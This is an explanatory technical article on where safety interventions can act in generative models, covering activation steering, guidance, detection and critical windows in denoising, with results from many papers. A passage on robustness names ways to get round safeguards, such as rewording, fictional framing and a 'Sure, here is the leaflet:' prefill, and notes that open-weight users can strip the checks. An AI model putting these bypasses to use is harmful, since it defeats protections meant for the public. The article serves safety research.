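# Where in a generative process a safety intervention should act

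## Steps, layers and token positions as places to intervene

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples to produce new text, images or other data. A chatbot writes its answer one token, or piece of text, at a time. An image generator starts with random noise and removes it over many denoising steps. Each token or step involves a computation that runs through a stack of layers. Developers who want to prevent harmful output therefore have to decide where to intervene as well as how. The *placement* of an intervention is the set of denoising steps, layers and token positions at which it acts. The same intervention can work at one placement and ruin the output at another.

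For example, a user who wants recruitment material for a terrorist group might ask a chatbot to write a leaflet and an image generator to make a poster to go with it.

### How the leaflet and the poster come about

Most chatbots run on an autoregressive model, a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from left to right. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the text so far, including the new token. The probability of a whole response is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where each factor depends on all earlier tokens. If the response to the leaflet request opens with "I'm sorry", the rest will most likely be a refusal, because refusals usually follow those words in the training data.

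The network behind each prediction is usually a transformer. It turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and runs that vector through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream at a token position, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the two updates for the token at position i as

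h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (at the next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. A 40-token request and a 260-token leaflet would produce 28,800 of these vectors in a model of GPT-3's depth, and an engineer with access to the network could alter any of them.

A diffusion model generates the poster differently, starting from noise or masked tokens and refining the whole output over many steps. For images, developers add random noise to training pictures and train a network to predict that noise. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes some of it. Papers often count these steps down from T to 0, which makes "early" and "late" easy to confuse. An early step is near the start of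 generation, when the image is mostly noise. According to earlier studies summarised in *Realiz3D* (2026), early steps mainly establish coarse structure and late steps fine detail. The denoising network also has layers, which differ in the level of detail they handle. It runs through all of them at every step and works on every region of the image at once.

Diffusion models can write text too. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model that starts with a response made entirely of placeholder tokens called masks. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, for instance those it gave the lowest probability. Attention in LLaDA runs in both directions, so the first word of the leaflet can depend on the last.

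### Why the three axes behave differently

An autoregressive model generates tokens in order, so its fifth step produces the fifth token of the response. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Token Positions* that text diffusion separates step from token position. A diffusion model may settle a phrase in the leaflet's closing paragraph at its first step and leave the opening word masked until late, so "intervene early" could mean early in the computation or early in the text.

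Steps build on one another, and so do generated tokens. If an intervention changes the poster at step 5, step 6 and every later step work from the altered image. An early intervention therefore has many steps in which to take effect, but those steps can also dilute it. It also has little information to act on, because a half-denoised image is hard to classify. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that methods that rely on a classifier's signal often get a weak or misdirected one when noise is high.

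At each step, the model runs its layers in order, then runs them all again for the next token. Suppose an engineer alters the residual stream at layer 15 while the chatbot processes the last token of the request. The alteration passes through the remaining layers but is not applied again when the model processes the next token. It can still affect that processing by two routes. Attention above layer 15 draws on the altered vectors at the earlier position, and if the alteration changed which token the model wrote, that token is now part of the text. Zhu and Zhu say they cannot tell from their own experiments how much each route contributes.

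To keep an intervention constant during generation, an engineer has to reapply it at every token. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) added a vector at three chosen layers for every token the model generated, and the layers above processed the addition like any other activation. Describing an intervention as "at layer 15" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify the token positions.

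### Where a safeguard can act on the request

The table follows the request from the model's training to the finished product.

| Point in the process | Chatbot writing the leaflet | Image generator drawing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Train the model to refuse | Train or edit the model so that it cannot draw the subject |
| Request arrives | Check the text of the request | Check the text and any uploaded picture |
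| Model processes the request | Alter activations at the request's tokens | Alter the vectors that represent the prompt |
| Generation under way | Alter or check activations at chosen response tokens and layers; check the partial text | Alter or check the image or activations at chosen denoising steps and layers |
| Output complete | Check the finished leaflet | Check the finished poster |

Companies rely heavily on checks at the start and end of the process. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a language model that checks requests before they reach the image generator, and a monitor that checks all input text and pictures and then the finished image. OpenAI tested the system with prompts it had written to elicit forbidden images. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and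 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that a user would have seen. For extremism, the category of the poster, no unsafe images would have reached the user, although the percentages are consistent with a test set of as few as 39 prompts. For sexual content, only 10.4% of the prompts led to a safe image and the safeguards blocked 89.1%, so safety depended almost entirely on the checks around the model.

That arrangement suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it does little for a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) are public. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that anyone can delete the checks and run the generator without them. They can also delete safeguards that act during sampling. An edit to the weights stays in every copy of the model, which is the main reason researchers have tried to erase concepts from image generators by retraining either their attention layers,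 a small add-on module, or the component that processes the prompt.

### Steering, guidance, detection and training

Steering means changing a model's internal activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and token position, v is a vector of length one that stands for a concept or behaviour, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. Researchers commonly find v by taking the average activation on texts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that do not. To block the leaflet, an engineer could add a direction associated with refusal.

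Some researchers build v from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features match a recognisable concept. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), for example, sums the directions of the features that are more active on toxic text than on neutral text. The method can also be used in text diffusion, where *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies the push at every denoising step, either to all positions or to a few that are reselected at each step.

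*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) works out how the next token's probabilities change as the steering strength α grows. At first, tokens related to the concept become more likely and the others less likely. At higher strengths, nearly all the probability ends up on a handful of tokens, which in practice means repetitive or broken text. The useful range lies in between and varies from prompt to prompt.

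Guidance is the usual way to redirect an image diffusion model. In its most common form, classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = D(without prompt) + w · [D(with prompt) − D(without prompt)]

A guidance weight w above 1 makes the image follow the prompt more closely but may degrade fine local detail, as *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) notes. Safety guidance adds a term that steers generation away from an unwanted concept. Classifier guidance, an older method, uses a separate classifier, which developers must train on noisy images and which adds computation at every step. The effect of guidance varies over time even when the weight is constant. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar,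 2025) finds that guidance influences the meaning of the image early in generation and tapers off as the model fills in perceptual detail.

Detection with stopping leaves the computation unchanged until the detector flags a problem, then ends the response, hides it or replaces it with a refusal. The detector may be a separate model that checks the text or image, or a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies an activation by a fixed list of weights and adds up the results to score one property, such as whether a request is harmful. This takes one such calculation per token, which Eshraghi and colleagues put at about a millionth of the compute needed to run the model.

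Training changes the weights, and the new weights apply at every token. Developers still choose which response tokens or denoising steps the training signal covers and which layers it may alter.

### What counts as working

Three criteria apply to all of these interventions. One is effectiveness, or how much the intervention reduces harmful output under ordinary conditions. For language models, researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe response. Wang and colleagues, like many others, use another language model to judge which responses are unsafe, so the rate also depends on how good that judge is.

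Robustness is how well the result holds when someone tries to get round the safeguard. The leaflet's author can reword the request, disguise it as fiction, or use a prefill, which is text placed in the response before the model begins to write ("Sure, here is the leaflet:"). A prefill is an obvious way to get round a safeguard that works only by changing the first few words of a response.

An intervention's side effects can include worse writing or images, lost capability on unrelated tasks, and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests such as a historian's question about how terrorist groups recruit. Eshraghi and colleagues measured the effect on writing quality in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, by steering it away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. When they steered every token, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is, with lower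 values for more fluent writing) rose from 23.0 to 41.2, and two AI judges preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one only 43% and 45% of the time. A low attack success rate means little without measurements of side effects, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

### Comparing placements fairly

The trade-off between effect and damage makes placements hard to compare. If steering at layer 20 has a larger effect than steering at layer 10, layer 20 may be the better place to intervene, or the steering there may have been stronger.

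The residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds to it, so the same steering strength α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the strength proportional to the length of the vector being steered. That helps, but it does not make all layers equivalent. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also scaled the push with the size of the activations, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a small model to about 188 at layer 24. The same settings therefore pushed about two and a half times harder at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to the stronger push. But the push was no larger relative to the activations, so layer 24's closeness to the output may also have contributed.

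Token positions raise the same problem, because a fixed strength applied to every token adds up to far more steering than the same strength applied to one. Zhu and Zhu found that, on the open model OLMo 3 7B, stronger steering could partly make up for steering fewer tokens. When they steered every token, increasing the strength added little safety and reduced capability considerably. An experiment that tests only one strength might therefore underrate steering a single token if that strength is weak, or make steering every token look too damaging if it is strong.

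Zhu and Zhu also derive an approximate exchange rate. To imitate a push of strength λ at a set of positions S by pushing at a single position j, the strength at j should be

β* = λ · (total attention on the positions in S) / (attention on position j)

If ten positions receive equal attention, a push at one of them has to be ten times as strong as a push at all ten to have the same immediate effect on attention. This scaling does not identify the best strength for changing behaviour, because repeated pushes also alter everything the model computes afterwards.

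Researchers have used two designs to compare steering methods and placements. Eshraghi and colleagues fix the steering strength α and the share of tokens that a method may steer, so that methods differ only in which tokens they choose. Their control steers tokens at random. Xenos and colleagues instead let each method use its best strength, provided that fluency and relevance to the prompt both stay above 85%. Zhu and Zhu do much the same for placements, with a floor of 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. The first design isolates the contribution of placement, but the fixed strength may suit one placement better than another. The second is closer to the decision that a developer faces, since developers can tune a safeguard before deploying it. The equivalent for detectors is to compare them at the same rate of false alarms, because otherwise a check on the first ten tokens of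 the leaflet can catch as much as a check on the whole text if it is also allowed to stop half of all harmless answers.

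## When an image's content is settled during denoising

The rule that early steps set coarse structure and late steps set fine detail is too imprecise for deciding where to place a safeguard. An engineer who wants to keep a rifle out of a recruitment poster needs to know at which step the rifle becomes fixed in the image. That step may be different for an emblem on an armband or the look of a news photograph. Researchers study this by changing one thing at a chosen step, letting the generator finish, and checking the final image. If the change appears there, the feature was not yet settled at that step.

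### Switching the prompt partway through

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) changed the text prompt partway through denoising, a method they call Prompt-Conditioned Intervention. The generator starts with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step, the researchers replace it with a prompt that adds one concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person", and the remaining steps use the new prompt. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then judges whether the person in the finished image is old.

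*Concept Insertion Success* (CIS) is the probability that a concept added at a given step shows up in the final image. To estimate it, the researchers repeat the switch from 100 different samples of starting noise and count the successes:

CIS(τ) = (images that show the concept after a switch at time τ) / (all images with a switch at time τ)

τ falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image). Repeating the procedure at every step gives a curve of how often a switch succeeds, which is usually near τ = 1 and almost never near τ = 0. The curve is summarised by τ₅₀ and τ₇₀, the last moments at which a switch still succeeds 50% and 70% of the time. Because τ counts down, a high τ₅₀ means that the concept is settled early. The gap τ₇₀ − τ₅₀ measures how abruptly the success rate falls. A narrow gap suggests a critical window, a short stretch of generation that determines a feature of the final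 output.

Some base prompts produce the concept anyway. A request for a plain face sometimes yields glasses. Such images would count as successes at every step, so the researchers discard the starting noise that leads to them. Where too little usable noise remains, they also push the base generation away from the concept. That push may make some concepts seem to be settled earlier than they normally would be, because the new prompt has to undo it. The judging seems more reliable. In a test on animals, four vision-language models gave closely matching curves, and rewording the base prompt moved the curves only slightly.

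The experiments covered about 800 combinations of concept and setting on five generators: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour settled earliest and most abruptly. Age and gender settled around the middle. Among the human features, accessories settled last. Their τ₅₀ on SDXL was 0.41, which means that adding an accessory still worked half the time at about step 24 of 40. Their τ₅₀ was 0.46 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Physical traits on Stable Diffusion 3.5 had a τ₅₀ of 0.69, which is less than a third of the way through denoising.

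Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are rectified-flow models, a newer type of model related to diffusion that learns a straighter path from noise to image. They generally settled concepts earlier and more abruptly than the other three models. The time scale may explain part of this difference, since the same τ can correspond to different amounts of noise in different models.

How late a concept can be added also depends on the setting. On SDXL, Sammani and colleagues could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and hospital scrubs to a person in a hospital later than to a person in the street. They had to add a horse to a living room earlier than a cat. Unusual combinations must be added earlier, presumably because a partly denoised living room already makes the model more likely to generate things that living rooms contain in the training data. Adding two concepts together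 mostly didn't change how late each could be added, but there were exceptions. For example, "female" and "sketch" could both be added later together than alone.

A safeguard often has to remove a concept rather than insert one, because the forbidden concept is in the prompt from the start. The researchers also ran the switch in reverse, from the prompt with the concept to the one without it. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, removal tended to stop working considerably earlier than insertion did. They attribute this to the concept having influenced the image since the first step. They found the deletion curves less stable and did not rely on them. Deleting a word is also a weak form of removal, because it does not push the image away from the concept. Still, an engineer who used an insertion curve to decide when a safeguard should start would probably start it too late.

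Acting early produces more of the intended change, but it also alters more of the rest of the image. In an editing test with 88 pairs of prompts, the researchers compared original and edited images using CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space where their similarity can be scored. When they switched prompts at the point where insertion succeeds 30% of the time, the edited image had a similarity of 0.93 to the original. When they switched at the much earlier point where insertion succeeds 90% of the time, similarity fell to 0.77, but the change matched the requested one about twice as well.

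### Composition, then style, then texture

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, altered the network's activations without changing the prompt. They trained sparse autoencoders on the updates that a block of layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes at each location in the image. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 5,120 features and used at most 10 or 20 of them for any one update. Activations change as the noise clears, so they trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps.

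What each feature stood for was determined using images generated from 40,000 prompts. Vision models outlined and named the objects in these images, and a feature was labeled "dog" if the region where it was active overlapped enough with the outlines of dogs.

With these labels, they could predict where each object in a prompt would appear in the image. The predictions were partly accurate even during the first step, before the network had finished computing its first noise estimate. At that step, the network's estimate of the finished image contains nothing recognisable. On 5,000 new prompts, the average overlap between predicted and actual regions at this step was about 0.26, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Two regions of equal size with that overlap would each share about 41% of their area with the other. Accuracy then improved and levelled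 off by the middle of denoising.

The layout may still be changeable at step one even if it can already be predicted. The sampler, DDIM, adds no fresh noise in its standard form, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole image, including its texture, and a perfect predictor could foresee all of it from the start. Testing whether a feature can still be changed requires an intervention.

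For composition, the researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image. If Δ is the block's update at one location and f is the direction of the object's feature, the edit is

Δ′ = Δ + βf inside the chosen quarter

Δ′ = Δ − f everywhere else

They scaled the strength β with the size of the feature activations at that location, and they used every feature that carried the object's label. For style, they added βf at every location. They applied these edits during the early (first 40%), middle (next 40%) or final (last 20%) stage of denoising.

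| | Early | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object lands in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Strength β of the placement edit | 4,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Style edit brings the image closer to the style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in CLIP similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Strength β of the style edit | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Visual difference from the unedited image (LPIPS) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

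The placement results come from trying to move ten objects to each quarter of the image, then locating them with a segmentation model. Early edits clearly worked, and later ones did little or nothing. However, the early edit was ten times as strong as the middle one. Tinaz and colleagues suspect it needed this strength because the network has connections that bypass the edited block. A stronger middle edit might have moved a few more objects, but it would probably have spoiled the images first. At a strength of 400, the edits already caused visible distortions, and one turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the large book that filled most of the scene. The final edits failed even though they were stronger than the middle ones.

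The style figures come from 1,000 prompts and three features, for cartoons, paintings and beach scenes. The paper's running text swaps the early and final success rates, but its detailed results list them as above. An edit counted as a success if it increased similarity to the style at all, so an edit with random effects would succeed about half the time. Against that baseline, 93% is a strong result and the other two are weak. The LPIPS scores, which measure how different two images look, help explain the failures. Early style edits rearranged the whole picture without giving it the style, and final edits changed only minor texture.

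The strengths are nearly equal here, but the features differ. Because each step had its own autoencoder, the researchers had to pick the early and final features whose labels best matched those of the middle ones. Labels were also less coherent at the first step than later. The early failure may therefore be partly due to a poor "cartoon" feature.

More recent generators also form their layout early. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) scored how well each model's prediction of the finished image matched the prompt at every step. The score rose steeply, then levelled off after about 11% of denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then the main layout was visible. They did not intervene in the process, so their results show when the layout appears but not how late it can still be changed.

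### The disagreement over style

Style was among the first features to become fixed when Sammani and colleagues switched prompts, but Tinaz and colleagues could control it only in the middle stage. A third measurement, by Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026) in *Not All Steps Matter*, places it later still. They compared prompts with and without a concept and measured how much the output of the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, differed at each of 30 steps. They call this difference concept energy.

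They did this for 36 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4: twelve kinds of sensitive or unsafe content (such as nudity, gore, weapons and hate symbols), twelve ordinary objects and twelve styles. On average, half the energy had passed by step 4.2 for the unsafe content, 6.3 for objects and 8.7 for styles, and 90% had passed by steps 13.6, 18.1 and 22.4, respectively. The order was the same on SDXL.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments measured different things. An insertion curve shows the last moment at which a new word in the prompt can restyle an image that began as something else. A direct push on the activations can be much stronger than a change of wording, and Tinaz and colleagues counted even a slight movement towards the style as success. High concept energy in late steps means that the style words still affect the computation, but they may only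 be maintaining a style set in earlier steps. Results also varied within the prompt experiments. By about τ = 0.5 on SDXL, it was too late to change the style of a bowl of fruit, but a kitchen interior could be restyled until later.

Most plausibly, a prompt sets the broad style early, but a strong intervention inside the model can still change it halfway through denoising. Testing both methods on the same styles and model would settle this.

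### Strong signals at steps that matter little

Concept energy is only a signal, and intervening where a signal peaks can be a mistake. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) studies one such case. An attention sink is a token that draws a disproportionate share of attention regardless of its meaning. Removing sinks from an autoregressive language model can damage its output, so many researchers regard them as essential.

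In Stable Diffusion 3, attention sinks were strongest in the early steps, but suppressing them then did not weaken the match between image and prompt. The strongest sinks in a middle layer drew about 9.5% of the attention. Wu and Summa suppressed them during the first fifth, a middle fifth or the last fifth of generation, and measured the match with a CLIP score called CLIP-T. From a baseline of 0.3288, the score changed by +0.0006 for early suppression, −0.0001 for middle suppression and +0.0002 for late suppression. Suppressing the sinks throughout changed it by −0.0007. All four changes were smaller than 0.002, which Wu and Summa had set as the smallest change of practical interest.

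The test of separate phases used only 32 prompts. In other tests of that size in the same paper, the margin of error was often around 0.003, which is larger than the threshold, so the test could have missed a modest effect in one phase. The evidence on removal at every step is stronger because it comes from a larger experiment. Over 553 prompts, the score changed by −0.0005, with a 95% interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007.

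Removing sinks changed the images about six times as much as removing the same number of random tokens. The layout, viewpoint and style shifted, but the prompted subject stayed. The subject is usually what matters for a safeguard, because changing only the gunman's pose in a recruitment poster doesn't make the poster harmless.

The same caution applies to detectors. In *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), a classifier recognised unsafe images from the predicted noise at every step tested. It did slightly better at late steps, when removing the content may be much harder.

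### Which unsafe content behaves like composition

Bandara and colleagues tested this directly for nudity. They suppressed the concept's directions in cross-attention during only part of the 30 denoising steps, then ran prompts that other researchers had designed to elicit nudity from protected models. To measure damage, they also scored how well images matched ordinary captions.

| Steps with suppression | Attack success rate | Share of concept energy | Match on ordinary captions |
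|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | – | 31.54 |
| 0–5 | 37.9% | 43% | 31.47 |
| 5–10 | 57.6% | 23% | 31.41 |
| 10–20 | 63.2% | 22% | 31.24 |
| 20–30 | 67.4% | 12% | 31.12 |
| All | 18.5% | 100% | 30.64 |

Suppression in the first five steps cut the attack success rate by more than 6 percentage points per step, compared with about 0.2 points per step in the last ten. Early suppression also did the least damage to ordinary images. Nudity, like composition, is thus settled early, and concept energy was a fair guide to where suppression would work. This fits an observation in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) that images largely keep the content set in the early steps even if the prompt changes later. Concept energy may have been a useful signal when sinks were not because it is specific to the unwanted content, whereas a sink attracts attention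 regardless of content.

However, suppressing the concept only in the early steps still let more than a third of the attacks succeed, about twice as many as suppressing it throughout. The insertion experiments suggest why. A safeguard that removes a concept for the first few steps and then switches off has much the same effect as a prompt switch. The image starts without the concept, and the remaining steps use a prompt for it. If the two cases are comparable, Concept Insertion Success estimates the chance that the concept will return, insertion curves indicate how long a safeguard has to stay on, and deletion curves indicate how soon it has to start.

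For unsafe content other than nudity, the stage at which it is settled can only be inferred. Bandara and colleagues reported energy only as averages over their twelve kinds of unsafe content, so hate symbols, for example, may be settled at a different stage from nudity. Sammani and colleagues mostly tested harmless concepts, as did Tinaz and colleagues.

A crowd at a rally, a body on the ground or a rifle that dominates the poster probably settles early, because each depends largely on which objects are present and where. An extremist emblem on an armband is more like an accessory, so it probably settles later. If a safeguard against the emblem switched off at step 24 of 40 on SDXL, the emblem might return about half the time.

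Photographic realism can make an image of an invented atrocity pass for news. Realism is a matter of style, and the evidence on style is too mixed to say how late in denoising a safeguard could still change it.

All these times probably depend on the scene being generated. If unusual combinations are settled early, a rifle is unlikely to reappear in a nursery once the first steps have produced the nursery without one. Suppression would have to last longer for a recruitment poster full of men in combat gear, because a rifle fits that scene.

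## A theory of why features are settled in narrow windows

Each denoising step changes an image only slightly, so it is not obvious why a generator should settle a feature within a few steps. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) explains this with a theory that covers both diffusion and autoregressive models. The theory treats a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as posters with a rifle and posters without one. Early in generation, the unfinished output could still end up in many groups, but by the end it belongs to one. The paper defines a critical window as the stretch of generation in which the possible outputs narrow from a larger group to a smaller one inside it.

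### Degrading an output and regenerating it

The theory is built around the forward-reverse experiment, which adds a chosen amount of noise to a finished image, such as a poster of a man with a rifle, and then has the generator denoise it as usual. After a little noise the rifle's outline is still visible, so the new poster will have a rifle too. With more noise, the new poster may still show the man, but whether he has a rifle is left to chance. With enough noise, the new poster is unrelated to the original. Generation passes through the same noise levels in the opposite direction, so the level at which the rifle stops being preserved is also the level at which generation normally determines whether there is a rifle.

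Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, ran this experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, added up to 100 steps of noise, regenerated the images, and used CLIP to check whether the person's gender was the same. After 80 steps, the gender still matched in over 80% of cases, but after 84 it matched in roughly half, about what chance would give. In a second test, with pictures of cars and a scale of 500 steps, agreement on the background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490. Agreement on the car's colour fell less sharply and at a lower noise level, between steps 450 and 470.

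For a chatbot, degrading an output means cutting tokens off the end. Suppose the model has written a story about a cat. If the cut leaves the first mention of the cat, the model's new ending will probably be about a cat too, but if the cut removes that mention, the new story may be about a dog. Writing from left to right reverses this cutting, as denoising reverses the adding of noise, so one theorem can cover both. The theorem requires only that each degraded version dep ​end on the original solely through the less degraded version before it.

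Li and colleagues tried the text version on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model had to fill five blanks, each by choosing between two words such as "Pirate" and "Ninja". The probability of getting the original answers back jumped exactly at the tokens where the model wrote each choice. This was an easy test, because anyone reading the text can see where the model makes each choice.

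Reasoning is a harder case. Li and colleagues cut models' worked solutions at successive points and regenerated the rest 100 times from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the same final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, this happened in 42.2% of the solutions from Llama, 30.2% of those from Phi-3 7B and 16.6% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Such jumps are therefore common in these models, but most solutions had none.

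### The theorem

The theorem measures how different two groups of outputs are by their total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum is over all possible outputs x, and becomes an integral for continuous data. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they never produce the same output. Someone who sees a single output, equally likely to come from P or Q, can guess its source correctly with probability at most (1 + TV)/2.

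Suppose the initial group contains posters of armed men, the target group contains all posters of men, armed or not, and the rest are posters without a man. Let t be the amount of degradation and ε a small tolerance. Two thresholds matter:

T_end = the smallest t at which TV(degraded initial group, degraded target group) ≤ ε

T_start = the largest t at which TV(degraded target group, degraded rest) ≥ 1 − ε²

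Beyond T_end, the noise hides whether the man is armed. Up to T_start, it is still clear that there is a man. The names follow the direction of generation, which starts at high noise, so T_start is the larger number when the theorem applies. Theorem 2 states that if a poster from the initial group is degraded by any amount between T_end and T_start and then regenerated,

TV(regenerated posters, target group) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

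where W is the probability that the model's output falls outside the target group divided by the probability that it falls inside. In other words, a poster of an armed man comes back as a typical poster of a man, with a rifle about as often as the model's posters of men usually have one. If at least half of the model's outputs are in the target group, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a distance of at most 0.17.

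The proof obtains the bound by adding two differences. The first is between regenerating from degraded posters of armed men and regenerating from degraded posters of men in general. Beyond T_end these starting points are nearly indistinguishable, and applying the same procedure to both cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the results differ by at most ε. The second is between the full model and an imaginary one that can draw only men, both starting from degraded posters of men. The imaginary model reproduces the target group exactly. The full model departs from it only when it misclassifies a degraded poster of a man as something else, which is rare below T_start, so this difference is at most ε · max(1, W)/√2.

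Li and colleagues find the edges of a critical window by applying the theorem twice. The setup above gives T_before, the noise level at and above which regeneration loses the rifle. Using armed men as both the initial and the target group gives T_after, the level at and below which the rifle survives. Whether the man has a rifle is settled between these levels, with generation entering the window at T_before and leaving it at T_after. One image can pass through several windows, such as one for the man and a later one for his rifle.

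The theorem places no condition on the shape of the data. Li and Chen's earlier version applied only to diffusion, assumed groups with a particular smooth, single-peaked shape, and had a bound that grew with the number of dimensions. But the new theorem does not guarantee that a window exists. If T_end is larger than T_start, no noise level satisfies both conditions, and the theorem has no consequences for that feature.

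The bound is also weak for rare groups. If armed men appear in 1% of a model's outputs, W is 99 when they are the target group, and a tolerance of 0.1 gives a bound of about 7, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. Bringing the bound back to 0.17 requires a tolerance of about 0.0024, which the posters meet only at lower noise. This weakness reflects a real effect, since a model that seldom draws rifles will usually resolve an ambiguous shape into something else.

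### Two clusters of points

The simplest worked example has two equally likely clusters of points, centred at μ and −μ, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. At noise time t, the forward process has shrunk the data to e^(−t) of its original size and added just enough noise to keep each cloud's spread at 1. The clouds therefore slide towards each other until they merge. For the choice between them, the paper gives

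T_before = ln‖μ‖ + ln 2 + ln(1/ε)

T_after = ln‖μ‖ − ln ln(1/(2ε²))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. With ε = 0.1, the formulas give these windows:

| Length of μ | T_after | T_before | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.63 | 5.99 | 4.36 |
| 200 | 3.93 | 8.29 | 4.36 |

For a length of 20, the centres are 3.9 standard deviations either side of zero at time 1.63, so the clouds barely overlap. At time 5.99 they are 0.05 either side, so the clouds are almost indistinguishable. Making the clusters ten times as far apart moves both edges of the window up by ln 10, or 2.30. Noise time counts up from the finished output, so the model chooses between widely separated clusters earlier in generation. This fits the finding that large differences in composition settle before small differences in detail.

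Both edges are conservative, and calculating the distances exactly instead of using the paper's bounds narrows the window for length 20 to 2.05–4.37. A regenerated point returns to its original cluster 99% of the time at the lower edge, 77% at noise time 3 and 53% at the upper edge, so the decision is spread across the window even in this idealised case.

### How narrow the windows are

A width of 4.36 is narrow only in that it stays the same however far apart the clusters are. The number of denoising steps it covers depends on the noise schedule, which sets how much noise the sampler removes at each step. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević et al., 2026) compares two common types of schedule for clusters like these. With the type used by Stable Diffusion 1.5, the window's share of the time before the clusters merge shrinks as the number of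 dimensions grows. The share does not shrink with the type used by another image generator, EDM2, which adds noise without scaling down the image. An engineer who finds a critical window at step 8 of one generator therefore cannot assume that another generator's window falls at the same step or is equally short.

The first accounts of these windows came from statistical physics. Raya and Ambrogioni, in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023), likened generation to a phase transition such as the one that makes a material magnetic. At high noise the process is balanced between possible outcomes, and at a critical noise level the balance becomes unstable and the image falls towards one of them. Biroli and colleagues later described three regimes, which *Score Shocks* (2026) summarises. Noise dominates at first, then the image commits to a class ("speciation"), and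 finally it may collapse onto a single training example. If ‖μ‖ grows like √d, where d is the number of dimensions, their calculation puts speciation at about ½ ln d. The formula of Li and colleagues gives the same result, since ln √d = ½ ln d. The physics methods locate the transition more precisely, but they are not rigorous and depend on a specific model of the data.

Some features may have no window. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Sclocchi and colleagues found in forward-reverse experiments that the class of an image changes abruptly at a certain noise level, while low-level features change smoothly. Li and Chen say that their theorems do not capture features that vary along a continuum, such as colour or height, because the proofs need clearly separated groups. The newer theorem also needs separated groups, so it applies better to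 the presence of a rifle than to the degree of gore or photographic realism.

In text, the width depends on how quickly the possible responses diverge. Li and colleagues give the example of a masked diffusion model that can produce only two responses, equally often, which differ at h positions. A single unmasked token at any of those positions reveals which response it is. The choice is therefore open only while nearly all of them are masked:

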